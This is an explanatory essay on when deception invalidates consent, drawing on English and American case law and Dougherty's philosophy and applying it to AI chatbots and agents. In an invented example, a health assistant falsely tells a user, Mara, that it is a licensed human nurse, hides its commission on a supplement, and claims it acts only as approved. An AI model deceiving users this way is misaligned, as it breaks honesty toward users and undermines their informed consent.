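# When AI Deception Invalidates a User's Consent to Advice or Action

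## What consent, reliance and deception mean

A person who consents allows someone else to do what would otherwise wrong them, but deception can invalidate that consent. If a chatbot lies and the user goes along with its proposal, the user may not have consented to what follows. Between people, whether a lie invalidates consent has long depended on what the lie is about. A patient who agrees to an examination by a man posing as a doctor may not have consented to it, while someone who sells a sofa to a buyer who lied about his own salary has usually consented to the sale. Lawyers separate lies about what the act is (fraud in the factum) from lies about a reason for agreeing to it (fraud in the inducement). AI systems can produce both kinds of lie, and while some users only want advice, others let the software buy, send or delete things for them.

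Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of US adults use AI chatbots for at least one health reason. Much of this use is reading, as people have long done with home medical guides. But it can also lead users to change a medicine, make a payment or give a stranger access to their private records, and then it matters whether their consent was valid.

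### Permission

Philosophers call the relevant kind of consent permissive consent. *Deception and Consent*, Dougherty's review of the philosophical debate, describes it as waiving a right against an interaction, which releases the other person from a duty not to engage in it. For example, a homeowner has a right that strangers stay out of her kitchen. Once she tells a plumber to come in, the plumber no longer wrongs her by being there. She keeps the right against everyone else, and she can still tell the plumber to leave.

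The word "consent" also covers agreements that bind the person who makes them, such as promises and contracts. People often give permission and make a binding agreement together, as when a householder lets a plumber in and agrees to pay. App users can do both with a single tap. A lie might affect only the permission or only the agreement.

*The Scope of Consent* calls permissive consent "radically discretionary". People may give it for good reasons or bad ones, on a whim, or to impress a boss, and it is still consent when the decision is foolish. Someone who lends a car to a reckless cousin has permitted the cousin to drive it, and a user who gives an app access to her calendar because she likes the logo has permitted that access. To show that her consent was invalid, a deceived user must point to something other than how poor her decision was.

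Permission also removes only one ground of complaint. A customer who lets a garage work on her brakes cannot object that the mechanics touched the car, but she can still object if they do the job badly.

Consent is valid when it succeeds in giving permission. In the encyclopedia entry *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) describes the philosophical problem as how informed, free and competent a person must be for their consent to be valid. American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has similar requirements. According to the ALI Adviser's *Torts*, the Restatement, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute publishes and judges often follow, requires capacity, absence of duress and absence of substantial mistake for actual consent. Deception matters to the last requirement because a lie can cause a mistake, but it is hard to decide which mistakes are substantial.

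The same Restatement recognises presumed consent, which covers cases where nobody asked. For example, a passer-by may tap a stranger on the shoulder to return a dropped glove. According to Simons (2026), in *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law*, presumed consent applies only if the person acting has no reason to believe that the other would have refused if asked. A designer relies on much the same idea when they let an AI agent skip a confirmation step because they are sure the user would have said yes.

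Invalid consent gives no permission, whatever the person said. In one of Dougherty's examples, someone impersonates a police officer to get into a person's home. The householder says "come in", but the impostor still lacks valid consent to be there.

Lawyers describe such cases in two ways that sound contradictory but differ mostly in wording. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1303. Invalid Consent* (2003), a standard jury instruction, jurors who conclude that the defendant obtained consent by fraud must find that the plaintiff "did not consent". Lord Nicholls, writing about contracts in the House of Lords' *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* (2003), treated consent as a question of fact: "Fraud can destroy legal rights; it cannot destroy facts." The two descriptions are compatible if we separate the householder's words from their effect, since she did say yes but did not give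 permission by saying it.

So "I never consented" can mean either that the speaker never said yes or that the yes did not count. Deception usually raises the second possibility. But the Californian instruction also covers a defendant who "exceeded" the consent given, which is closer to never having said yes, as when a user approves one purchase and is charged for two.

### Void and voidable agreements

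A void agreement never had any effect. Suppose a courier asks someone to sign for a parcel, but the paper is really a guarantee of a stranger's loan. On the traditional view, the signer has guaranteed nothing.

A voidable agreement remains in effect until the deceived party cancels it. If a dealer winds back the odometer on a used car and sells it as nearly new, the buyer still has a contract. On discovering the truth, the buyer can return the car and recover the price, or keep it and claim damages for any loss.

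Fraud ordinarily makes a contract voidable, and Lord Nicholls explained why in the House of Lords. In his example, a seller falsely presents a football shirt as the one Bobby Moore wore in the 1966 World Cup final. The buyer wants only that shirt, but he agrees to buy the one on offer because he believes it is the right one. The law treats this as enough agreement to form a contract, which the buyer can cancel because the seller lied. Nicholls dissented on the outcome of the case, which concerned a crook who had used another person's name, but the general rule is settled.

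The difference between a void and a voidable contract matters most when an innocent third person is involved. Nicholls recalled an 1897 case in which a crook ordered brass rivet wire on letterhead that advertised a large factory, never paid, and sold the wire on. That contract was voidable, and the manufacturer could not recover the wire or its value from the later buyer. In an 1878 case, another crook obtained 250 dozen cambric handkerchiefs by posing as a respectable firm. That contract was void, so the later buyer, who had honestly paid for the goods, had to pay the manufacturers as well. Nicholls found the distinction unconvincing, since both crooks had in substance lied about whether the seller would get paid.

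Philosophers sometimes use "void" and "voidable" more loosely than lawyers do. Dougherty, for example, writes that fraud about inducements typically leaves a property exchange "legally void", where an English lawyer would expect "voidable".

Cancellation suits goods and money because people can return them, but it can't undo someone's reading of a diary. When the permission concerns a body or private information, the deceived person usually learns the truth afterward, so the useful question is whether the permission was valid when they gave it.

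### Reliance and deception

Reliance is acting on a statement because one believes it. A commuter who leaves her umbrella at home because the forecast is dry has relied on the forecast, but she has not given the forecaster permission to do anything.

A person can also rely on a statement by not acting. USLegal's *Justifiable Reliance Law and Legal Definition* reproduces the rule from an earlier Restatement that the recipient of a fraudulent misrepresentation can recover a financial loss only if he relied on it "in acting or refraining from action", and only if that reliance was justifiable. Gallup found that 14% of people who had recently used AI for health information or advice, an estimated 14 million US adults, had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days because of it. Some of that advice may have been sound, but even then, the people who skipped a visit relied on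 it without giving anyone else permission to do anything.

Deception, in the broad sense, is causing a false belief. Dougherty's narrower definition requires the deceiver to cause it intentionally. A deliberate false assertion qualifies, and so does a misleading truth or an omission that creates a false belief. Silence that leaves an existing false belief in place does not qualify, and neither does keeping a secret. Dougherty notes, for example, that he is concealing his address from his readers without deceiving them. People disagree about whether a chatbot can intend anything, and many of its false statements were not intended by any person either. The broad sense is therefore safer to use for AI, with "intended" added where intention matters.

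### Three complaints

People who discover a deception tend to make three complaints together: "I was lied to", "I was harmed by relying on it" and "I never consented". A lawsuit that Dougherty recounts involves all three. Ana Margarita Martinez's husband, Juan Pablo Roque, left their Florida home and reappeared days later on Havana television, as a spy whom Cuba had sent to infiltrate the dissident community in the United States. Martinez sued the Cuban government, arguing in part that the fraud made her consent to sex with him invalid, because she would have refused had she known. She won millions of dollars in damages, but Cuba did not contest the suit, so it never challenged her argument about consent. One can believe that Roque wronged her badly by lying, and that she suffered for having trusted him, and still be unsure whether her consent was invalid.

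Complaints about deception, reliance and consent are easier to tell apart in small cases. If a guest tells his host that the burnt soup was delicious, the guest has lied, but the host loses nothing by believing him, and the guest was not asking permission for anything.

A person can be harmed by relying on a statement even when nobody lied to them or needed their consent. For example, a friend truthfully tells a walker that a mountain path was clear that morning. The walker sets out because of this, meets fresh snow and breaks an ankle.

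The third complaint applies on its own when a neighbour finds a family's back door unlocked while they are away, reads on their sofa for an hour and leaves everything as it was. He tells no lie and does no damage, but he needs their permission and does not have it.

Mixed cases are more common in practice. In Dougherty's example of bargaining over a car lease, the owner misleads the customer about the lowest price he would accept. She may well pay more than she needed to because she believed him, but Dougherty considers this fair play in commerce and the lease valid. By contrast, a researcher who misrepresents the risks of a clinical study does not have the participants' valid consent, and this seems equally true for participants who come through in perfect health.

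Fraud and lack of consent also require different proof. One American decision, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation*, requires a plaintiff who alleges fraud to show that the defendant made a false representation, knew it was false or was reckless about its truth, and intended the plaintiff to rely on it, and that the plaintiff reasonably relied on it and suffered damage as a result. She does not have to show a lack of consent, so she could prove fraud while accepting that she agreed to the whole arrangement. The family with the unlocked door could prove almost none of these elements, but the neighbour would still be a trespasser.

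### Mara and the health assistant

Mara, an invented user, has a regular prescription and uses a health assistant on her phone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user in line with the user's expectations. Mara's assistant fits this definition. One company, the developer, built the underlying model. Another, the operator, offers the app to the public and chooses the model's instructions and persona.

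Mara lets the assistant read her medical records, changes her dose on its advice, pays for a supplement it recommends, and authorises it to cancel one prescription order and place another.

These acts differ in who does what. With the records, Mara gives the assistant access to something private. Users are divided on this step. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 29% of Americans who use chatbots for health would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one, while 26% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. The dose is a special case because Mara takes the tablets herself, so it is unclear whom she would be permitting to do what. The supplement involves a sale and a payment. In the last case, the assistant deals with a pharmacy in her name, and the pharmacy sees a cancellation and a new order but not the conversation that led to them.

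The assistant may also falsely tell her that it is a human nurse, that it is licensed, that it has no stake in the supplement (the operator takes a share of each sale), and that it will do only what she has approved. All four are outright statements, so there is no need to decide whether silence on the same points would have been deceptive.

Each falsehood can occur without the others. An assistant might admit to being software and still claim a licence, or disclose the commission and then place an order that Mara never saw. A falsehood may also matter to one of her acts and hardly affect another, so there are sixteen pairings of falsehood and act to consider. How much each falsehood matters also depends on Mara's priorities. She might care a lot about talking to a human being and very little about the licence, or the reverse.

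The example doesn't depend on a bad outcome. The new dose may suit Mara, the supplement may work as labeled, and the right tablets may arrive on time. She would then have no harm to complain of, but she could still ask whether she agreed to any of it.

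## Which lies void consent in law

No single legal rule determines which of the assistant's four falsehoods would void Mara's consent. A lie may void consent in one area of law but not in another, partly because a criminal court decides whether to punish someone, while a contract court usually decides who bears a loss. Most judges still start from the distinction between fraud in the factum (about what the act is) and fraud in the inducement (about a reason for agreeing to it). The English courts have tested this distinction most severely in cases about sex, where the act cannot be undone.

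### What happened and why the person agreed

In *Boro v. Superior Court* (1985), the California Court of Appeal took its statement of this distinction from a criminal law textbook. In fraud in the factum, "what happened is not that for which consent was given". In fraud in the inducement, the lie concerns only "some collateral matter", and the consent is as effective as any other.

On one view, fraud in the factum means that the person never consented to what happened, not that she gave a consent that the fraud made invalid. Murray (2023), in *Sexual Offences and Defined Consent*, traces this idea to Victorian cases about men who posed as healers. The judges in those cases found that the complainant had agreed to treatment and the defendant had done something else.

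Any act has several true descriptions, and whether someone consented to it can depend on which one is used. Suppose a man gives a pint of blood after a collector tells him it will go to a hospital, and the collector sells it to a cosmetics laboratory. If the act was "having a pint of blood drawn", the donor knew what was happening, and the lie only gave him a reason to do it. But if it was "giving blood to patients", he never agreed to what took place.

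Courts faced this problem in cases where a man had sex with a woman by impersonating her husband. According to the textbook quoted in *Boro*, some judges held that the wife had agreed to intercourse and that intercourse was what happened, so the fraud lay in the inducement. Others held that she had agreed to marital intercourse and that what happened was adultery. An Irish court took the second view in *Dee* (1884), where the chief judge called the man's identity part of the "essence" of the act. Both sides distinguished fraud about the act itself from fraud in the inducement, and disagreed only about how to describe what the woman had agreed to.

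### Clarence and Linekar

In 1888, nine of thirteen English judges held that a man named Clarence had not committed an offence by sleeping with his wife without telling her that he had gonorrhoea. The High Court explained in *Monica v DPP* (2018) that the leading opinions in *Clarence* rejected a general rule that fraud destroys consent. They allowed only two exceptions, for lies about the nature of the act and lies about who was doing it. A wider rule would have made bigamists and seducers guilty of rape and left courts with "very subtle metaphysical questions".

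More than a century later, the Court of Appeal did not widen the exceptions in *R v Linekar* (1994). A 17-year-old had agreed to pay £25 for sex with a woman who worked occasionally as a prostitute, and he left without paying. She said he had forced her, but the jury convicted him of rape for a different reason. When the trial judge asked, the foreman explained that the defendant had never intended to pay and that this fraud had invalidated her consent.

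The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. The complainant had agreed to sex, and to sex with the defendant, so neither exception applied. The judges relied on a 1983 report by a law reform committee, which thought that few people would call a man a rapist for promising a fur coat he never meant to buy. The committee wrote that "somewhere a line must be drawn" and thought it "inherently unsatisfactory" to let each jury decide which frauds counted.

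### The close-connection test

Section 74 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 defines consent as agreeing by choice, with "the freedom and capacity to make that choice". Section 76 keeps versions of the two old exceptions as conclusive presumptions. If the prosecution proves that the defendant intentionally deceived the complainant about the nature or purpose of the act, or impersonated someone she knew personally, the defendant cannot argue that she consented. Judges therefore read section 76 narrowly, although in *Devonald* (2008) they applied it to a man who had posed online as someone else.

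In 2011, the High Court considered whether other lies could invalidate consent under section 74, in a case about Sweden's request to extradite Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. One allegation was that a woman had agreed to sex only if he used a condom, and that he had secretly not done so. The judges had to decide whether this would be a crime in England. They held that section 76 did not apply, but that a jury could still find that she had not consented under section 74. They did not decide whether the allegation was true, and no court ever tried it.

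*Assange* showed that more lies could negate consent than the judges in *Clarence* or *Linekar* had allowed, but it did not establish how many more. In *Monica*, which concerned an undercover police officer, the High Court drew from *Assange* the test that a lie can negate consent if it is closely connected to the nature or purpose of the act, and not merely to "the broad circumstances surrounding it". The judges left open whether Parliament had changed the law in 2003 or the common law had developed.

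The Court of Appeal's decision in *McNally v R* (2013) is the hardest to fit with the others. The defendant, a young woman, had presented herself for several years as a boy called Scott, and the complainant agreed to sexual contact believing this. The defence argued that gender was a personal attribute, like age, wealth or marital status, whereas the lie in *Assange* concerned a feature of the act. The court rejected this argument, holding that a lie about wealth would "obviously" not be enough to void consent, but that on any common-sense view, deception about the defendant's sex changed the sexual nature of the acts. It took its appeal to common sense from a High Court ruling earlier that year about a man who had broken a promise concerning contraception.

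In *R v Lawrance* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a man's lie about his fertility did not void the complainant's consent to sex. Jason Lawrance told a woman he had met through a dating website that he had had a vasectomy. She told him she did not want to risk pregnancy and agreed to sex without a condom only because he reassured her. The next morning he messaged her to confess that he was still fertile. She later found that she was pregnant and had a termination.

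A jury convicted a man on two counts of rape after he lied to a woman about having had a vasectomy, but the Court of Appeal quashed both convictions. The judges accepted that she would have refused had she known the truth, but held that this but-for test was not enough. People also lie about being married, their politics and their jobs, and some of these lies are central to the other person's decision. A bigamist's second spouse may never have agreed to sex without the false wedding, yet the bigamist does not commit rape. The court reasoned that the lie about the vasectomy concerned the "risks or consequences" of the act, not its physical performance. The judges added that a woman who lied to a man about her own fertility would be in the same position.

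### Why hidden filming counted

In October 2025 the Court of Appeal considered a new kind of concealment in *R v BVA*. A man had filmed himself touching a woman sexually, and she learned of the video from the police in 2022. At trial she seemed to accept that she might have agreed to the touching, but she was adamant that she would never have agreed to being filmed, especially with her face showing. The man said she had agreed to both. The jury convicted him of sexual assault, and he appealed on the ground that filming could not, in law, negate consent to touching.

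Before ruling on this, the judges drew four propositions from the earlier cases. First, failing to disclose something can count just as an express lie can. Second, it is not enough that the complainant would have refused had she known. Third, the hidden matter must be closely connected to the sexual activity itself, judged by the activity's nature, purpose and performance, and not merely to the surrounding circumstances. Fourth, common sense helps in applying this test, but the court must first set the limits within which a jury uses it.

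The proposition about silence came from *Lawrance*, where the judges called deceit and deception "very slippery concepts". A false impression can come from a plain lie, an evasive answer or a person's conduct, and the judges saw no principled way to make consent depend on which of these the defendant used. People still do not have to volunteer every fact a partner might care about, because a concealed matter must pass the same close-connection test as a spoken lie.

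The trial judge in *BVA* had instructed the jurors to convict only if they were sure that not being filmed was a condition of the woman's consent, that the filming was so closely connected to the touching as to be part of it, and that the man had no reasonable belief that she consented. Her refusal to be filmed was therefore necessary but not sufficient for a conviction.

The Court of Appeal held that the connection could be close enough. The man held the phone near her in one hand while he touched her with the other, and the filming started and stopped with the touching. Making the video was a central, if not the only, purpose of the touching. The appeal judges agreed with the trial judge that filming turned something private and passing into something that could become public and permanent.

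Lawrance's fertility predated his meeting the complainant and did not change what either of them did, only what might result. In *BVA*, by contrast, the man was filming the woman during the activity without her knowledge. The judges doubted whether comparing the cases was useful, but they considered the filming "far more closely connected" to the activity than a background fact about fertility or health.

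They also limited the ruling to its facts. In another case, filming might be only a background circumstance, and then failing to disclose it would not void consent.

### How principled the line is

The judges in *BVA* conceded that the authorities were "not necessarily always easy to reconcile" and that there might be "no bright lines to draw". They were right about cases in the middle of the range, such as *Assange* and *Lawrance*, which are hard to tell apart, although a sham medical examination is easy to distinguish from an undelivered fur coat.

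A woman who wants to avoid pregnancy may not have consented if she insists on a condom and her partner secretly leaves it off, but she has consented if she relies on his false claim to have had a vasectomy. The trial judge in *Lawrance* called the distinction between the act and its consequences "artificial". Krebs (2020), in *Rape, consent and a lie about fertility*, objects that consent can still depend on subtle differences in how contraception works, which are difficult to justify. The Criminal Law Reform Now Network (CLRNN) argues that a vasectomy makes a physical difference too, and that the test in *Lawrance* appears to lack the moral justification that such a serious offence needs.

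*McNally* makes the distinction harder to defend. The judges in *Lawrance* explained *Assange* by noting that the woman had placed a physical restriction on what she agreed to. But the Court of Appeal had already rejected a very similar explanation in *McNally*, because the condom was not a "feature" of the offence. The judges in *McNally* accepted that the acts were physically the same whoever performed them, so the lie should not have mattered if physical performance were decisive. The judges in *BVA* dealt with this by saying that the test was not limited to strict physical performance. That accommodates *McNally* but weakens the reason given in *Lawrance* for quashing the convictions.

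The word "purpose" is no clearer. In *BVA*, the man's purpose of making a video helped bring the filming within the act. In *Linekar*, the woman's purpose was to earn £25. The lie about payment completely defeated that purpose but did not affect her consent. The judges seem to count the purpose of the act as the defendant carries it out and ignore the complainant's reason for taking part. The rule is usable, but a deceived person would find it odd.

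A hidden camera also shows how the test can miss what the deceived person minds about. If a man leaves a small camera running on a shelf all evening, it might count as a background circumstance, because he neither holds it nor builds the encounter around it. But the recording would be just as permanent, and the woman's face just as recognisable, as if he had held the camera.

The best defence of the line is that it limits punishment. Rape carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment and bigamy seven years, and people need to know in advance which lies are serious enough to count as rape. The but-for test would make the offence depend on whatever each complainant cared about, from religion to income. The claimant in *Monica* proposed a compromise in which a lie would count if it was both objectively serious and critical to the person deceived. Her lawyer thought this would exclude lies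 about wealth and include lies about marital status. The High Court replied that many people care a great deal about a partner's finances. An objective filter would also have judges decide what people ought to care about, and the court said that such a filter "sits uneasily" with a concept based on individual choice.

The law can also protect someone without declaring her consent invalid. In *R v B* (2006), the court held that a man's failure to disclose that he had HIV did not negate consent to sex. It added that the consent "did not include consent to infection by the disease", so it would give him no defence to a charge of harming her by transmitting it. On that approach, a person can consent to an act without accepting a risk that the other party has hidden.

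The close-connection test has some merit as a limit on a grave offence, although *McNally* and *Lawrance* are still hard to reconcile. It is much less convincing as a general account of when a deceived person has given permission. Section 74 defines consent only for sexual offences, so an English court dealing with a payment or a set of medical records would not be bound by the test.

### Boro and section 892B

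The same problem is starker in American criminal law. In *Boro*, a man calling himself Dr Stevens telephoned a hotel clerk and told her that a blood test showed she had a dangerous and perhaps fatal disease. He said she could have painful surgery for $9,000 or, for $4,500, sex with an anonymous donor whom doctors had injected with a serum. She could not afford either, so he offered to accept $1,000 as a down payment. She agreed because she thought she would otherwise die, and the caller came to her hotel room posing as the donor.

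Prosecutors charged him with rape under a law covering victims who were "unconscious of the nature of the act", arguing that she had believed it was medical treatment. He replied that she had known it was sex. The California Court of Appeal agreed with him and stopped the prosecution on that count. In the court's view, the lie was still fraud in the inducement, even though it had given her an overwhelming reason to agree. He still faced charges of attempted theft and burglary.

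California now has another way to punish such a lie. A section in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* makes it an offence to procure consent to sex through a false representation that is meant to create fear of injury or death, and does. The fear must also be enough to make a reasonable person act against their free will. The maximum sentence is four years. Prosecutors using this offence don't have to argue that the victim misunderstood what the act was.

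Tort law gives more weight to harm. The Judicial Council of California reprints section 892B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an older version of the American Law Institute's summary. Under that section, consent to someone's conduct generally covers all the consequences. But consent is ineffective "for the unexpected invasion or harm" if the person gave it because of a substantial mistake about "the nature of the invasion" of their interests or about how much harm to expect. The other party must have known about the mistake or caused it by a misrepresentation.

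Under section 892B, unlike the English test, a mistake about harm can be enough to invalidate consent even if the person understood the act itself. Clarence's wife knew what the act was but not that it might infect her, so she would have a good argument under this section. The complainant in *Lawrance* could make a similar one about pregnancy. Consent can also be invalid without a lie if the other party knows about the mistake, as when a masseur sees that a client thinks "deep tissue" means something gentle and carries on without correcting her.

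Linekar's lie probably wouldn't void consent in an American tort claim, just as it didn't in the English prosecution, because it concerned neither the act nor any harm from it. Judge Richard Posner used a similar example from the Restatement in *Desnick v. ABC* (1995), a case about undercover television reporters. A man who pays for sex with a counterfeit banknote does not commit battery, the tort of harmful or offensive touching. Posner wrote that a man who conceals a venereal disease does commit battery. He added that sex obtained under the pretence of medical treatment "certainly is battery", so the hotel clerk in *Boro* could have had a civil claim even though the rape charge failed.

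### Contracts

Contract law applies the distinction between void and voidable agreements. Under section 163 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a person's apparent agreement has no effect if a misrepresentation hid the character or essential terms of the deal and if she neither knew them nor had a reasonable opportunity to learn them. The person who signed a courier's form that was really a loan guarantee might rely on this rule. If the courier had left her alone with a page clearly headed "Guarantee", she would have had a reasonable opportunity to learn what it was, and she would need another ground for escaping the contract.

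In most cases, that ground comes from Section 164, which makes a contract voidable if a misrepresentation induced a party to agree, she was justified in relying on it, and it was either fraudulent or material. A misrepresentation is material if it would likely persuade a reasonable person to agree, or if the speaker knows it would likely persuade this particular party.

A contract can be voidable even if the false statement behind it was an honest mistake. Suppose a couple selling an apartment tell the buyer that no repair bills are outstanding, because the building's manager told them so. The manager was wrong, and the new owner will owe $20,000. The couple have not lied, but the buyer can still cancel the sale if the statement helped persuade her and she was justified in trusting it. She does not have to prove what the sellers knew or intended, though she would if she sued them for fraud.

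Section 164 is easier to apply to software than most of the rules about sex because it doesn't require proof that a person or the software meant to deceive. If an operator's chatbot confidently misstates what a supplement contains and a customer buys it for that reason, she can seek to cancel the purchase, though she would have to show that the statement counted as the operator's own.

When someone outside the contract deceives one party, the rule protects the other party if they are innocent. If a friend persuades a buyer to take a boat by inventing its racing history, and the seller doesn't know this, the buyer can cancel only until the seller, in good faith, has given value or materially relied on the deal. Once the seller has handed over the boat, the buyer is normally bound, and her complaint is against the friend.

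Under California law, a portrait painter who took on a commission because of a promise like Linekar's could cancel the contract. The California Supreme Court (2013) noted that state law treats a promise made without any intention of performing it as a form of "actual fraud". The statute, in Casemine's *Cal. Civ. Code § 1572*, also covers a speaker who asserts something false with more confidence than his information warrants, even if he believes it. He must still intend to deceive the other party or to induce them to enter the contract.

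A deceiver usually cannot protect himself by adding a clause to the contract. In *Pacific State Bank v. Greene* (Justia), people who had signed loan guarantees claimed fraud, and the bank argued that their claim failed because they had acknowledged reading the documents. The court answered that fraud makes the whole contract voidable, including any clause that would excuse the fraud. The acknowledgment did not settle whether the signatories had reasonably relied on what the bank told them.

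### Entry to premises and access to data

*Desnick* arose from an ABC television investigation of an eye clinic that did large numbers of cataract operations. Reporters sent people with hidden cameras into the clinic's offices to pose as patients. A producer had told the clinic's owner that there would be no undercover surveillance. The clinic sued for trespass, arguing that it would never have admitted the visitors if it had known who they were.

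The clinic would almost certainly have refused to admit the visitors had it known their real purpose, but it lost its trespass claim. Posner observed that a restaurant critic who hides her identity is not a trespasser, although many restaurants would turn her away if they recognised her. But someone who enters a house by pretending to read the gas meter is a trespasser, even if he only wants to look around. Both lied to get in, so the lie alone cannot explain the difference. Posner explained it by the interest that trespass law protects. A householder wants to keep strangers out of a private home, and the false meter reader defeats that wish. A restaurant owner wants people to come in and order dinner, which the critic does. The clinic's offices were open to anyone who wanted an eye examination, and the visitors neither disrupted its work nor intruded on anybody's private life.

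This approach is more useful than just choosing between rival descriptions of an act because it gives a reason to prefer one. But judges must decide which interests an area of law protects, and they may disagree. A clinic has a real interest in not appearing on national television, but Posner argued that trespass was the wrong claim for defending that interest.

In *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), two reporters used false résumés to get jobs in supermarkets, where they secretly filmed how staff handled food. The federal appeals court followed *Desnick* in holding that the false résumés did not make the reporters trespassers when they arrived for work. But it upheld a finding of trespass based on the filming, with only a dollar in damages. By recording in areas closed to the public, against their employer's interests, the reporters broke their duty of loyalty as employees and went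 beyond the permission they had to be there.

The decision treats lies told to obtain permission separately from what people do once they have it. The supermarket had validly let its new employees into the stockroom, but only for the work it had hired them to do. A court can therefore find a trespass without deciding that the original permission was invalid. It is often easier to show that someone exceeded their permission than that the permission was invalid.

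A federal appeals court applied these ideas to stored data in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004). During a commercial lawsuit, one side's lawyer sent the other side's internet provider a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, covering all of that side's email, with no limit on date or subject. Without legal advice, the provider put 339 messages on a website, where the lawyer and her client read them. Many were private or unrelated to the dispute. A judge later found the subpoena plainly unlawful, and people whose messages were exposed sued under the Stored Communications Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to stored messages.

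The provider had authorised the access, but the court held that permission obtained this way was no better than the permission a householder gives to someone posing as a meter reader. It relied on section 892B and asked whether the provider had made a substantial mistake about the nature of the invasion. The provider believed it was obeying a lawful demand, when it was giving a private opponent access to its customers' mail. If the lawyer knew or should have known that the subpoena was invalid, she could not rely on the provider's consent. The court allowed the claim to go ahead.

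Under *Theofel*, deception can invalidate the permission a person gives by clicking or uploading, which matters for anyone who gives software access to a mailbox or a medical record. But the judges kept the old limit, so a lie that only made the provider more willing to help, such as a false promise to pay for its time, would probably have left the authorisation in place.

| Lie or concealment | Body of law | Effect |
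|---|---|---|
| A promise to pay, with no intention of paying | English sexual offences | Consent stands |
| A promise to pay, with no intention of paying | American contract law | Contract is voidable |
| Hidden filming of sexual touching | English sexual offences | Can negate consent to the touching |
| Hidden filming by visitors to an office open to the public | American trespass law | Consent to entry stands |
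| Hidden filming by employees in staff areas | American trespass law | Consent to entry stands, but the filming exceeds it |
| A guarantee passed off as a delivery form | American contract law | No contract, if the signer had no reasonable chance to find out |
| An honest but material misstatement | American contract law | Contract is voidable |
| An invalid subpoena passed off as valid | American stored-data law | No valid authorisation, if the sender knew or should have known |

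## Why deception can defeat consent

Philosophers of consent mostly set aside the different roles of criminal and civil courts and ask why deception should ever invalidate consent. Dougherty sorts their answers into two groups. On duty-first accounts, consent fails because the person who obtained it broke a duty not to deceive, while on awareness-first accounts, it fails because the person who gave it did not know enough about what she was agreeing to.

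A typical lie breaks a duty and leaves the other person ignorant, so the two accounts usually agree. They can disagree when someone has a false belief that nobody meant her to have, such as when a chatbot invents a fact about itself.

### Broken duties and missing knowledge

Suppose a woman lets a man photograph her garden because she thinks he is illustrating a school textbook. He is actually scouting for a property developer, and she would have refused had she known. He may have lied to her about the textbook, or she may have confused him with another visitor without his realizing it. A duty-first theorist can say that he lacked permission if he lied but had it if the mistake was her own. Dougherty considers this the main advantage of the approach, because many people think it matters how a false belief came about.

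Duty-first theorists often compare consent to a fair transaction, in which each side must avoid threats and certain kinds of lie, but it is hard to decide which kinds. Bluffing over the price of a car lease is fair, for example, but paying with counterfeit money is not. In medicine, Dougherty starts from what doctors must disclose. If a doctor has to tell a patient about a risk, she must not lie about it or hide it either. Other parts of life have no such professional code to settle what must be disclosed.

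The legal philosopher Joan McGregor suggests that whether deception defeats consent depends on what people expect. Most people know that dates exaggerate their income, but nobody expects a stranger to impersonate their husband. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, replies that the frequency of a wrong has no moral significance in itself. Even if impersonation became so common that it no longer surprised its victims, they would not have consented.

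Awareness-first theorists begin with what the consenter has to know. If the woman needs to know what the photographs are for, that explains why the man must not lie about it. Duty-first theorists have to explain the purpose of such duties in some other way. But on the awareness-first view, her own misunderstanding invalidates her permission as much as his lie would, which many people find hard to accept. Awareness-first theorists can soften this result by saying that the innocent photographer lacked permission but did nothing blameworthy.

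### The deal-breaker argument

In his 2013 paper, Dougherty attacks what he calls the Lenient Thesis, the view that it is only a minor wrong to deceive someone into sex about matters such as one's hair colour, job or romantic intentions. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is seriously wrong to have sex with someone who has not given morally valid consent.
2. A person who deceives someone into sex does not have that person's valid consent.
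3. So it is seriously wrong to deceive someone into sex.

"Deceiving someone into sex" here means using a lie to hide a deal-breaker, a feature of the encounter that makes the other person unwilling, all things considered. Suppose a man pretends to like a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation, and they later have sex. He has not deceived her into sex if his real opinion of the umbrella would have made no difference to her by then.

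Dougherty defends the first premise against philosophers who think the seriousness of the wrong depends on harm. Someone who has sex with a comatose patient might cause no injury and make sure nobody ever finds out. Harm can make the wrong worse, but the act is seriously wrong even without it, and Dougherty thinks the missing consent explains why.

The second premise is more controversial. In Dougherty's main example, Victoria makes clear that she only wants to sleep with someone who shares her love of nature and peace. Chloe served in a war zone as a soldier but says she was there as a humanitarian, and she pretends to love animals. They spend the night together. Anyone who thinks Victoria consented has to explain how Chloe's deception differs from an impersonator's. The usual explanation is that a partner's identity is a core feature of sex, while her career is peripheral. Dougherty objects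 that this ranks Victoria's reasons for her, even though she should be the one to decide what matters. Identity can also matter less than the usual explanation assumes. If a man is having sex with two partners and briefly mistakes one for the other, he may still be consenting, because he is happy with either.

Dougherty then gives an example that doesn't involve sex. Aisha wants to leave her dog in a friend's apartment. She knows that the friend loathes Chihuahuas, so she says the dog is a Great Dane. The friend hands over the key and comes home to find a Chihuahua. Aisha cannot defend herself by pointing out that the friend agreed to let her dog in, and Dougherty sees no relevant difference between Aisha's position and Chloe's.

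His third argument relies on what he calls the Intentions Thesis, which holds that people give up only the rights they intend to give up. Intentions have limits that people never state or even think about. The friend does not intend to let in a rabid dog, even though she never thought about rabies. If an encounter has a feature that a person would refuse to accept, she did not intend to allow that encounter and so has not consented to it.

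The Intentions Thesis leads to an awareness-first account, with the usual drawback. In one example, Candace stores some antique skis in Courtney's basement with Courtney's agreement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused had she known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney did not validly consent, but he thinks Candace is fully excused. He argues that if Candace had known about Stalin and hidden it, Courtney's consent would clearly have been invalid. Since Courtney's state of mind is the same in both versions, he concludes that her consent must be invalid in both. This follows only if validity depends on Courtney alone, which a duty-first theorist denies.

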